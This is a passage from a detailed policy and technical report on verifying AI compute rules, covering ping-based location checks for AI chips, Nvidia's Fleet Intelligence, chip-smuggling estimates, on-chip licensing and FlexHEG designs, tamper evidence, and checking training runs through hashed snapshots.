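Most of this work involves searching a lot of material for the few items that matter, which existing AI does well. Epoch AI already uses AI tools to find and search local permit databases, although its researchers still do some of the searching by hand. The IAEA is developing AI applications for safeguards. A chip inspectorate could use AI to pick out likely buildings in satellite images, read customs forms and company accounts in many languages, and match the register against factory and electricity records. Software could also review the camera footage and send inspectors only the minutes in which somebody opened a cabinet. People could do all of this without AI, but it would take more staff and time.

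Software would save the most work in the search for undeclared sites, but false alarms limit the saving. If it examined a million commercial buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have to rule out a thousand buildings to find perhaps one real site. Better software, or a second source such as electricity records, would shorten the list. Inspectors would still have to get inside the remaining buildings, and how long that takes depends on the government that controls access.

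## Can AI chips show where they are without new hardware?

Inspectors learn where a chip is by visiting it. A server can do part of that job over the internet by sending the chip a message to sign and timing the reply. Engineers call this delay-based or ping-based location verification. Most of the demand comes from US export controls. American officials want to know whether chips that went to a buyer in Malaysia are still there or have gone on to China.

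### How the timing works

The verifier needs servers, usually called landmarks, whose locations it is sure of, and it can rent them from cloud companies. A landmark sends the chip a random number to sign, checks the returned signature, and records how long the exchange took.

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If a reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the verifier sends a challenge, the signal travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the verifier. In general, a round trip of *T* seconds puts the chip within 100,000 × *T* kilometres. Busy routers and indirect cable routes only add delay, so the verifier sends many challenges and uses the fastest reply.

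An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its replies, but can't make it look nearer. The verifier therefore asks the owner to show that the chip is close to a landmark in a permitted country, and investigates if the owner can't. It doesn't try to prove that the chip is in China.

Showing that a chip is outside China is harder near the Chinese border. Hainan, the Chinese province nearest to Singapore, is about 2,000 kilometres away, so a chip there needs at least 20 milliseconds to answer a Singapore landmark by fibre. A chip in Singapore should answer in a few milliseconds, which leaves a wide margin. Hanoi is only about 130 kilometres from the border, so a landmark there would need a reply within 1.3 milliseconds to rule out China. The landmark would have to be in or near the city, with a good connection to the data centre.

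Signals can also travel faster than they do in fibre. Radio and laser links through the air run at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, so a cautious verifier would assume a signal speed of 300,000 kilometres per second.

| Fastest round trip | Farthest the chip can be, by fibre | Farthest at the full speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 ms | 30 km | 45 km |
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
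| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

The chip also needs time to sign. If that takes 5 milliseconds, the fibre radius grows by 500 kilometres. The verifier can measure the usual signing time and subtract it, but subtracting it is safe only if nobody can sign faster with the same key, for example after copying it to a quicker processor.

In practice, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to tell countries apart, which is what export controls need, but too coarse to distinguish neighbouring data centres. GPS is far more precise, but its signals are easier to fake, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI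 Policy and Strategy (IAPS). GPS also works poorly inside data centres.

### What can go wrong

Somebody who has extracted a chip's key could use it to answer from an ordinary computer beside the landmark while the chip ran in another country. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel therefore suggest identifying each chip by a fingerprint of measurable hardware quirks instead of a key. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. Those tests can't show how well it would work with a million chips, or against an owner who tries to imitate a fingerprint.

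A relay is a computer in a permitted country that passes each challenge to a chip somewhere else. By itself it does not defeat the check, because sending the challenge on to the chip and the signature back adds delay. Relays do defeat older methods that look up an internet address in a table of locations. Van Oorschot (2015), a computer security researcher at Carleton University in Canada, described that weakness when the worry was web users hiding behind proxies, and also warned that an adversary could corrupt the delay measurements. Some later protocols account for cheating by the people who do the measuring. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) adds signatures and hashes to ordinary pings, so that the result holds even when a large fraction of the participants lie.

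An owner can also keep a chip offline. The verifier then can't tell where it is, but can see that it has stopped responding, which is useful if the rules require owners to reply. However, chips also go offline for legitimate reasons. If 1% of a million registered chips are switched off on a given day and come back within two weeks, flagging every unresponsive chip daily would produce 10,000 false leads, while flagging only those offline for 30 days would produce hardly any. A smuggled chip would stay offline past that point, and investigators would start with whoever bought it. This check would miss chips that were never registered.

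Finally, landmarks may be too sparse. If the nearest one is 800 kilometres from an honest data centre, the fastest possible reply takes 8 milliseconds, and a circle with an 800-kilometre radius can easily include a restricted country. Renting more servers, especially near the borders of restricted countries, would fix this.

### From demonstrations to a price

Developers have already demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100s, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built its own version, which it had already demonstrated privately, according to The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). Such demonstrations show that the chip can sign a message and that a server can time the reply. They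 show much less about how well the check would withstand someone who could gain millions of dollars by beating it.

The H100 dates from 2022, so the demonstrations also show that location checks don't need new hardware. A firmware update would be enough to add the feature, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. The IAPS paper estimates that a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports compulsory location checks, estimates that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, or roughly $36,000 to $50,000 each. At those prices, the scheme would cover its costs by stopping 20 to 30 chips from being smuggled. That calculation leaves out investigators' time, which would probably cost more than the servers.

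### How many chips smugglers move

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, and the estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the compute in China. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025. That figure counts physical chips, so it is consistent with Epoch's median if the average smuggled chip was about one and a half times as powerful as an H100.

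The low end of Epoch AI's range is close to the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips already documented in indictments and press investigations. If the high end is right, about four-fifths of all smuggling has gone undetected. Even the documented amount is more than 20 times the 13,000 H100s needed for a nine-month run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI's median estimate is about 50 times that number.

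Smuggling is easy partly because chip designers often don't sell to the final user. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, most of them outside the United States, and any of them can divert it. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the investigative nonprofit C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities and through intermediaries in Southeast Asia. Kondi also examines who owns a $4.6 billion chip importer that was already under American scrutiny.

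*Tracking AI Chips*, an October 2026 CSET report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, examined which checks would help most, and Feldgoise explained its findings to Tavenner. The report compared physical inspections, postal inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation on whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based geolocation met all four standards. The others fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

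The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips each method would catch for its cost. Physical inspections did not catch more chips per dollar than pings in any scenario, which is unsurprising because a server can test a chip every day for almost nothing, while an inspector has to fly there. Feldgoise still thinks pings have serious limitations and wants inspectors to follow up on the leads they produce. He expects the checks to deter some smuggling by making it more expensive, but says nobody can know how much.

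### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The largest system now in use is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia presented in December 2025 as an optional service for keeping data centres healthy. The customer installs a small program on each server. The program sends readings of each GPU's power use, temperature, workload and errors to Nvidia, but it can't change any settings. The customer sees the readings on a dashboard.

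The agent also runs an attestation check, daily or on demand. According to Nvidia, its service compares the GPU's signed measurements with reference values and returns a pass or a fail. Fleet Intelligence offers attestation only for the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and not for Hopper, the H100's generation. If the H100 demonstrations used the chips' own keys, this limit comes from Nvidia's software, and a later version could support Hopper.

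Public accounts disagree about how the system establishes location. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, which draws on Reuters, describes measuring the delay to Nvidia's servers, with about the same accuracy as other internet-based methods. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes a combination of delay and other technical readings. Nvidia's launch article covers attestation in detail but describes no timing check. In the user documentation, each machine belongs to a "compute zone", such as a data centre or a country. According to Nvidia's *Inventory* page, the customer's own agent passes this zone label to the service.

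A dishonest customer can enter a false location label, but a timed and signed reply can be used to check it. Without the timing, Fleet Intelligence would be closer to the inventory software that CSET found insecure than to the pings CSET recommended.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States. The records will support audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, according to *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia will also keep sending people to customers' sites to confirm that chips are where they should be. Earlier that month, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware) reported that cloud providers in the region already had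 to enrol to become official Nvidia partners.

Nvidia gave no start date, list of chip models or penalty for companies that refuse. It says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Even if each were as powerful as four H100s, that would be about 1% of the roughly 40 million H100-equivalents now in the world. Most of the customers covered so far also chose to install the tool, which smugglers are unlikely to do. The new requirement will reach some less willing customers, but not a shell company that buys servers and doesn't call itself a cloud provider.

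### Security, privacy and trust

One security worry is that location-reporting software could become a back door for spies or a remote off switch. The CAIS Action Fund answers that ping software would only confirm a chip's approximate region and couldn't reveal the models, data or calculations. This is true of the ping itself, which needs only a random number and a signature, but it assumes that the software does nothing else. Nvidia has published its agent's code so that customers can check this, although they can't inspect Nvidia's servers in the same way.

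Advocates answer privacy concerns by saying that chip operators already collect far more revealing data than location, such as each GPU's power use and temperature. That is a fair defence of a bare ping but a weaker one of Fleet Intelligence, which collects those same data and keeps them for 365 days by default. A competitor could use a year of records showing when each GPU was busy to work out when a company did its big training runs. A separate tool that only signed and replied would avoid this. Some honest owners, such as armed forces, keep their computers off the internet, so inspectors would need to visit them.

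A more basic objection is that location reveals little about use. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* made this argument in May 2025, and it still holds. A GPU in Singapore may serve an American firm's customers, or it may belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China, and its replies would take equally long in both cases. Nor would its response time show that a Chinese company was renting a GPU in Malaysia over the internet. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats checks on who uses a chip, and for what, as separate problems. The Tech Policy Press article also argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale because chips sit deep inside servers in opaque data centres. That argument has not held up well, since software on the server can reach the chip without anybody opening the cabinet.

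The checks also need the chip maker's cooperation. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. Any keys inside chips Huawei designed itself would belong to Huawei, so an American verifier couldn't use them. CSIS also asks whether such measures would preserve foreign buyers' trust in American technology. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that new US export rules were also slowing down honest buyers who had already passed background checks. He was happy to install Fleet Intelligence, though, if it helped them get approval.

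### Whether any step needed advanced AI

No part of a software-based location check needed advanced AI to build. Pings and digital signatures date from before the 1990s, researchers had published ways to verify an internet user's location by 2015, and the chips already contain keys. *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, in the trade magazine Semiconductor Engineering, describes the methods as mature, though no single one suits every case. In CNAS (2025), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended software-based location checks as a practical step. In December 2025, Nvidia confirmed that it had working software. It made the software compulsory for some customers less than a year later, when its stance on export controls changed.

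Existing AI would speed up parts of the work. A programming agent could write the signing software and its tests in days. AI could also learn how long signals normally take between particular networks, which would tighten the distance estimates, and pick out the suspicious cases among thousands of chips that have stopped replying. This would save weeks on a job that a small team can finish within about a year. AI would not speed up persuading owners to install the software or sending someone to check in person when a chip stops replying.

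This answer holds for smugglers, but more landmarks or faster networks wouldn't help the verifier against a state laboratory that can read a chip's key.

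## How close to ready are controls built into AI chips?

A chip that can sign a reply to a ping can also sign other statements, such as which firmware it is running. Engineers have proposed features that build on this, from signed reports to chips that stop working when their permission runs out. Researchers call these features on-chip controls or hardware-enabled mechanisms. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence only reports, but several of the proposed designs would let someone other than the owner switch a chip off.

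Many of the parts needed for these controls are already in everyday products. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) notes that iPhones block unauthorised apps and that Google checks remotely whether the chips in its data centres have been compromised. AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia all sell chips with many of the necessary features. But the commercial versions mostly assume that an attacker can't take the hardware apart, and a government cheating on a treaty could do so because it would own the hardware.

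### Secure start-up and attestation

Nvidia's H100 already has secure boot and attestation. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), Nvidia fuses keys into each GPU at the factory. The server's main processor can check the GPU's signed report about its firmware, but the report doesn't cover the work the chip is doing.

Confidential computing adds some of that information. It runs a program inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how the companies EQTY Lab and Mithril Security use confidential computing to record how a developer trained a model. The hardware signs a record of the software it starts with, then of the code and data the developer loads. An auditor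 with the full logs can compare them with the signatures.

A developer can still run other software and keep no record of it, so the signed records are most useful for compute accounting, where the verifier treats every chip-hour without a record as unexplained. Also, in April 2025, Nvidia's version did not yet work across several servers, and the largest training runs use thousands. Nvidia had suggested that its next chips would support larger groups.

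Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in trusted execution environments. Some flaws leak secrets through the processor's timing or power use, and others let attackers break the protection by inducing errors. Intel's SGX, one of the best-known versions, has had a long series of both. Software updates can't fix all of these flaws because some of the cryptography is built into the silicon. Manufacturers generally don't promise protection against sophisticated physical attacks. Petrie and Aarne think the technology may be good enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break it. They see it as a stopgap for use between rival states, backed up by tamper-evident seals, extra sensors and intelligence agencies.

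### Licences that expire

An attestation report can't stop a chip from working, but an expiring licence can. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a simple version of what researchers call offline licensing. A regulator sends the owner a small signed file for each chip, which permits a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. Petrie's example permits 10¹⁵ cycles, which is about a week of running at 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly an H100's speed. The chip then follows these steps:

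1. When it starts, it looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It checks the regulator's signature, checks that the licence is for this chip, and checks that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
3. If everything is in order, it permanently records the licence number and begins work, counting down the allowance.
4. When the allowance reaches zero, it stops and looks for another licence.

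Chips without an internet connection can use the system too, because the owner can request licences by email and load them by hand.

The permanent record stops an owner from reusing a licence, but it needs memory that the owner can't rewrite. The H100 appears to have some, because it already blocks old firmware versions. Petrie guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. If each licence used up one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits and a five-year life would need licences that last 18 days on average. A regulator who wanted to halt the chips in an emergency might have to wait 18 days, or longer if owners had saved up licences. Restarting would also waste licences, because this design discards the unused allowance when the power goes off. As an alternative, Petrie suggests that the chip send the regulator a new random number to sign each time it starts. This needs no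 such memory but makes the system more complex.

A licence gives the regulator almost no information about where a chip is or what it is doing, but the regulator can demand that information before renewing the licence. Petrie and Aarne suggest renewing only after auditors have seen evidence that the owner kept the rules. Licences would also make smuggled chips less valuable, since the buyer couldn't be sure of getting further licences. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes a similar case for licensing firmware, but concedes that such measures are "not intended to achieve perfect security".

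Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock by licence, according to Ansari. Offline licensing for AI chips still lacks the firmware and a regulator to issue the licences. The chip maker would have to cooperate, because the chip accepts only firmware that its maker has signed.

### Thousands of switches on one chip

In the firmware design, an attacker who defeats the licence check can use the whole chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading thousands of separate checks across the silicon. Each check is performed by a small circuit, called a security block, that controls something the chip needs, such as a switch that routes data left or right. The block generates a random number, and the regulator signs it. The block then checks the signature with a public key wired in at the factory. If it receives no valid licence, it eventually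 stops its part of the chip, and the calculations go wrong.

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks one by one without damaging the circuits beside them. The main type of block stores no secret, so there is no key to extract. Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors is too few once engineers add protection against leaks and induced errors. Leak protection matters less here because the main block holds no secret, but error protection would need extra circuits. Even if every block were three times as large, 10,000 of them would take up only 1.5% of the chip, so lack of space is unlikely to stop the idea. Issuing the licences also looks manageable. Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, which comes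 to about 23,000 signatures a second. Ordinary servers could do that, though it would be harder if several governments had to sign each licence with separately guarded keys.

Like the firmware licence, this design controls whether a chip runs but doesn't show what the chip computes. It has to be built into new chips, so it can't be added to existing ones. According to Ansari, nobody had manufactured a chip with this design or tested one against physical attacks as of April 2026.

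### Limits on traffic between chips

Another approach is to let every chip run but stop large numbers of them from working together. Scher and Thiergart would do this by using cables and inspectors to keep chips in groups of 128. A chip could also enforce the limit itself. Ansari describes a proposal, which began with a request for comments from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, to limit chips to exchanging less than 1 gigabyte (GB) a second with any chip outside an approved group. An H100 can already exchange 900 GB a second with its neighbours, but no existing chip has this restriction.

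A verifier can use a limit like this to determine how many chips can efficiently work together, but not what they are doing. A limit of 1 GB a second is also probably too high. The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion internal numbers, across several continents and combined the results only once every 38 minutes. At two bytes per number, a full copy is 20 GB, which one chip could send in 20 seconds under the proposed limit. A group of 128 chips sharing the work could send a model with a trillion numbers in about 16 seconds. It is unclear whether developers can train the strongest models this way, but the limit wouldn't prevent it.

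Chips that only answer questions in text could work with a much lower limit on how fast they send data. If a chip produces 10,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second at four bytes each, it needs to send only 40 kilobytes a second, 25,000 times less than the proposal allows. At that speed the 128 chips would take four and a half days to send the trillion-number model once. Services that produce video would need a higher limit. Owners also could no longer use the restricted chips for the large training runs that a treaty permits.

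### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which is meant to check what a chip is doing without revealing it. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) set two main requirements. Nobody should be able to bypass the check, even by sophisticated tampering, without permanently disabling the chip, and governments should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

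*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), written for the British research funding agency ARIA, describes a fuller version. A small guarantee processor sits beside the AI chip, or between it and the outside world, where it can examine the data and instructions passing through. A secure enclosure surrounds both. If somebody breaks into the enclosure, it erases the secret keys and, in some versions, destroys the chip. The guarantee processor can sign a statement such as "this model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train" without disclosing the model or the exact figure.

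To make that statement, the guarantee processors have to add up work spread over many chips. Petrie and Aarne propose that each one keep a list of the operations done by every chip whose work could have influenced its own data. Whenever a chip sends data, the list goes with it, and the receiver keeps the higher figure for each chip. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, the first would add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The list gives the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the list would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data they already exchange.

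A developer could try to cheat by saving a half-trained model and loading it later as ordinary data, which would restart the FLOP count at zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors inspect incoming data, or that the system accept only data that is at least a few months old. They calculate that with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 30 months.

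A guarantee processor can't tell whether someone searching for software flaws intends to fix them or exploit them, because the calculation is the same. It also can't monitor chips that lack one. Enforcing more complicated rules, such as a ban on a particular training method, requires software that recognises the method even when a developer disguises it, and nobody has written that yet.

Several components for these controls already exist. Network cards contain programmable processors and can encrypt traffic, and Amazon uses its own cards as a security boundary in its data centres. Engineers could also build on OpenTitan, an open-source security processor. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising part for outsiders to modify, because owners can replace it without redesigning the AI chip. The card doesn't carry traffic that stays within a rack of connected chips, although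 it may be able to read the chips' memory.

Ansari notes that nobody has worked out how much the guarantee processor would slow a chip down. Petrie and Aarne estimate one part of that overhead, the encryption of data passing between H100s, at about 3% of the chip's computing power. They roughly guess that developers would accept an overhead of 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances and 5% if regulations required it. By these estimates, encryption alone would exceed what developers would accept without regulation, and would leave about 2% for everything else with it.

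### How ready each control is

Ansari's survey covers 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. It sorts them into four grades adapted from the technology readiness scale, which engineers use to rate inventions from 1 (an idea) to 9 (a proven product). "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working prototypes or products. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to being built. Where publications disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious grade.

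| Mechanism | Grade in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Inspections on site | Currently deployable |
| Location checks by software | Near-term |
| Attestation with existing commercial features | Near-term |
| Attestation that withstands a state | Requires R&D |
| Licences enforced by hardware | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches within the chip | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D |
| Traffic limits outside the chip | Near-term |
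| Traffic limits within the chip | Speculative |

The grades describe what people have built, and a design may be unbuilt because it is difficult or because nobody has paid for it. The grades can also be out of date. Ansari graded location software near-term four months after Nvidia confirmed it had a working version. Ansari alone assigned the grades, using published work, so they can't reflect secret projects inside chip companies or intelligence agencies.

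Ansari then considers four ways the mechanisms might be used: regulation within one country, agreements between two states, a multilateral treaty with its own inspectorate, and voluntary industry rules. A national regulator can get by with cloud companies' billing records, identity checks on customers and the power to cut off an account, all of which are available or nearly so. Companies acting voluntarily can use some of the same tools. Two states can rely partly on export controls and location checks.

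A treaty inspectorate can't count on cloud companies to report honestly on the governments that regulate them. It has to check states that own the chips, control the buildings and don't trust one another's equipment. Ansari's core tools for this are inspections, controls on the chip supply chain, FLOP counters on chips, proof of training, FlexHEG and off-switches. The last four require R&D, so Ansari finds treaty verification the hardest of the four cases. A treaty whose members accepted intrusive inspections could still start with the tools that are ready.

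The number of countries matters less than this division suggests. If the United States and China made a bilateral agreement to limit training, each would have to check a rival on the rival's own territory, which is the same difficulty a treaty inspectorate would face. Ansari's bilateral case looks easier partly because it includes export controls, which a government can impose without the other side's consent.

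### Keeping a key from the chip's owner

Off-switches can work without a secret on the chip because the chip only checks the regulator's signature. In attestation, the chip itself has to sign, so it must hold a private key, and the owner has ample opportunity to look for it. Petrie's method of avoiding secrets therefore doesn't work for location checks, signed training records or FlexHEG certificates.

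One defence is to derive the key from tiny irregularities in the enclosure, so that cutting it open destroys the key. The chip must still read out the key to use it, and an attacker might intercept it at that point. Petrie and Aarne judge that a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but say it is hard to estimate how much it would cost to do so for each additional chip.

How much this weakness matters depends on the effort needed to extract each key. Suppose a state laboratory can extract one a day. A nine-month run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 13,000 H100s, and extracting their keys would take one laboratory more than 35 years, or 100 laboratories about four months. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP over the same period needs only 130 chips, which one laboratory could finish in about four months. The same hardware may therefore be good enough to enforce a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP but useless for enforcing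 a limit of 10²⁴.

This reasoning applies only to attacks that work on one chip at a time. A flaw in the firmware could affect every chip that runs it, and anyone who stole the maker's signing key could approve altered firmware for all of them. Petrie therefore wants independent experts to test the firmware and wants chip makers to reward people who report flaws.

### Tamper evidence on a million machines

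Ansari argues that controls don't have to be unbreakable. As with nuclear safeguards, it may be enough that a state can't tamper with many chips without leaving evidence for inspectors. Petrie and Aarne agree in cases where compliance with a rule only needs to be checked. If the hardware must also enforce the rule in future, the enclosure has to disable the chip before an attacker can get past the controls.

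Good tamper-resistant enclosures exist for small security devices. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four products from IBM and Private Machines with the top rating under FIPS 140, a US government security standard. Nobody had publicly reported breaking any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. An AI chip is harder to enclose because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure has to let air or liquid through for cooling without letting tools in.

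Enclosing a whole rack is quicker to design than enclosing each chip, but it makes repairs harder because technicians can't replace one faulty chip without opening the whole enclosure. If each chip in a 72-chip rack had a 5% chance of failing in a year, the chance of no failures that year would be only about 2.5%. Owners could include spare chips and leave the faulty ones inside, provided the network could work around them.

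Inspectors also have to recognise tampering when they see it. At a site with 700,000 chips, 160 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one gap if 13,000 chips are missing. If the owner has instead tampered with 13,000 chips, and inspectors spot tampering only one time in ten, they need about 1,600 checks for the same chance. If one seal in 1,000 broke by accident each year, inspectors at that site would also have to explain about two broken seals a day. At the same rate, enclosures that destroyed their chips at each false alarm would cost the owner roughly $28 million a year, assuming $40,000 a chip.

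### Trusting the factory

All of this depends on the factory having made the chip as designed. *SCARF* (2024), a paper on protecting chips from sabotage during manufacture, describes how an untrustworthy factory could add, replace or leave out circuits. Ansari considers this a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips, because one alteration can affect a whole production run. Under a treaty, China could suspect a hidden American back door in Nvidia's chips, and the United States could suspect that Huawei's chips give false reports.

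Inspectors can take random chips apart and compare them with the published design. If a factory had altered 1% of its chips, destroying 300, at a cost of about $12 million, would give a 95% chance of picking at least one altered chip. But the inspectors would then have to notice the change, which might be a few transistors among 80 billion. That difficulty is a strong reason to put the checks in a small, separate guarantee processor with an open design. Petrie and Aarne also suggest installing three of these processors from different manufacturers and acting only when at least two agree.

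*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the available methods and finds that none gives enough protection by itself. It recommends combining several, with the strictest checks for the most important chips, and having neutral bodies do the checks. Those bodies would need access to production data that chip companies guard closely.

### How long the work would take

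Published estimates range from months to years, mostly because they describe different things.

| Estimate | What would be ready | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Petrie, 2024 | Licensing firmware that remains open to physical attack | 3 to 6 months to develop, up to a year to deploy |
| Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | One version of FlexHEG, designed and tested, for fitting to existing chips | Under 2 years |
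| CNAS, 2024 | Stronger hardware security on new AI chips | 18 months to 4 years |
| Petrie and Aarne, 2025 | FlexHEG in use, by firmware update or added parts, if this goes smoothly | 2 to 4 years |
| Petrie and Aarne, 2025 | Changes to all the leading AI chip designs | 1 to 4 years |

RAND, an American research organisation, also published a detailed study of on-chip controls in January 2024. Petrie and Ansari both draw on it, but take their dates for new hardware from CNAS. On readiness, Ansari cites RAND's warning that more research is needed to keep the controls secure when an adversary has the chips.

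Petrie's estimate is the shortest because it uses security features that chips already have and accepts that a well-equipped attacker could defeat them. Scher and Thiergart's estimate ends when a design has passed its tests, before anyone has fitted it to large numbers of chips. They say most of the verification methods they studied need years of research. CNAS assumes leading chip firms do the work, with full knowledge of their own designs, while Petrie and Aarne plan for an outside team that might have little help from those firms. CNAS proposes releasing the controls in stages, with firmware updates first, then tamper evidence, and finally tamper-proofing that would reduce the need for inspections.

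The shorter deadlines have already passed. Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, but Ansari found in April 2026 that nobody had manufactured a chip with it. This doesn't show that the estimates were wrong, because they all assumed a serious effort. Even after a control is ready, older chips without it will stay in use for a long time, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out.

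Petrie and Aarne also estimated the labour for their version of FlexHEG. The enclosure would take 2 to 10 person-years, the guarantee processor 12 to 44, accurate recording of what the chips compute about 24, and software to check those records against the rules 4 to 14 or more. The total is about 42 to 92 person-years, so a team of 30 could finish in one and a half to three years if it never had to wait for components or for other work on the project. Between two-fifths and two-thirds of the labour is mathematics and software, where AI agents could help most. They suggest a budget of $10 million to $100 million, at most about 0.3% of the cost of the computing equipment in a one-gigawatt data centre. That would pay for a working system, but fitting it to the machines in large data centres would still require the cooperation of chip makers and data centre operators.

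## Can a developer prove what a training run did without revealing secrets?

Controls inside a chip could report its firmware and perhaps limit its use, but a compute threshold applies to a whole training run. To check a run, a verifier has to learn what data, code and settings the developer used and how much computing the run took, and companies keep those details secret. The developer can let the verifier repeat parts of the run on sealed computers, or produce a mathematical proof that the run went as described. Repeating parts of a run takes little enough computing to be practical, but researchers have forged the records this method relies on. A good mathematical proof is close to impossible to forge, but making one takes thousands of times as much computing as the work it covers.

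### Snapshots and transcripts

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a scheme that much of the later work on treaties draws on. A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so during training each chip holds a slice of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In Shavit's scheme, the firmware pauses each chip at random moments, copies its slice and records a hash of the copy. If the developer knew the moments in advance, it could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. The developer also keeps a transcript containing the settings, the training data in order, and full copies of the model (checkpoints) saved at regular intervals.

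Suppose a developer trains a small model on four chips for 1,000 steps, adjusting all the weights once per step, and saves a checkpoint every 100 steps.

1. At step 437, the firmware on the third chip records the hash of that chip's slice.
2. After the run, the developer gives the verifier hashes of the transcript but keeps the transcript itself.
3. Weeks later, an inspector picks the third chip at random, checks its serial number, looks for tampering and reads out the hash.
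4. The developer must now supply a slice that produces this hash and a transcript that explains the slice. Both go into a trusted cluster, a set of computers that both sides have checked and that has no outside connection.
5. The cluster loads the checkpoint from step 400, repeats the next 37 steps with the listed data, and compares its third slice with the one from the chip.
6. It also repeats a few of the ten 100-step segments, chosen at random, and checks that each ends close to the next checkpoint.

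The verifier learns whether the files matched their hashes, the results agreed, and the run followed the rule. The data and the model stay in the cluster.

If five of the ten segments are false, repeating three of them has a 92% chance of exposing at least one. If only one is false, the chance falls to 30%. Real runs have more segments, so repeating a small share of them can be enough. With 10,000 segments of which 1% are false, repeating 300 has a 95% chance of exposing at least one and takes 3% as much computing as the training did. A site with 100,000 H100s in constant use would need about 3,000 trusted chips to repeat that share of its work as it goes. More frequent checkpoints would reduce the computing needed to repeat each segment but take more storage. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each fills two terabytes, so 10,000 checkpoints fill 20,000 terabytes.

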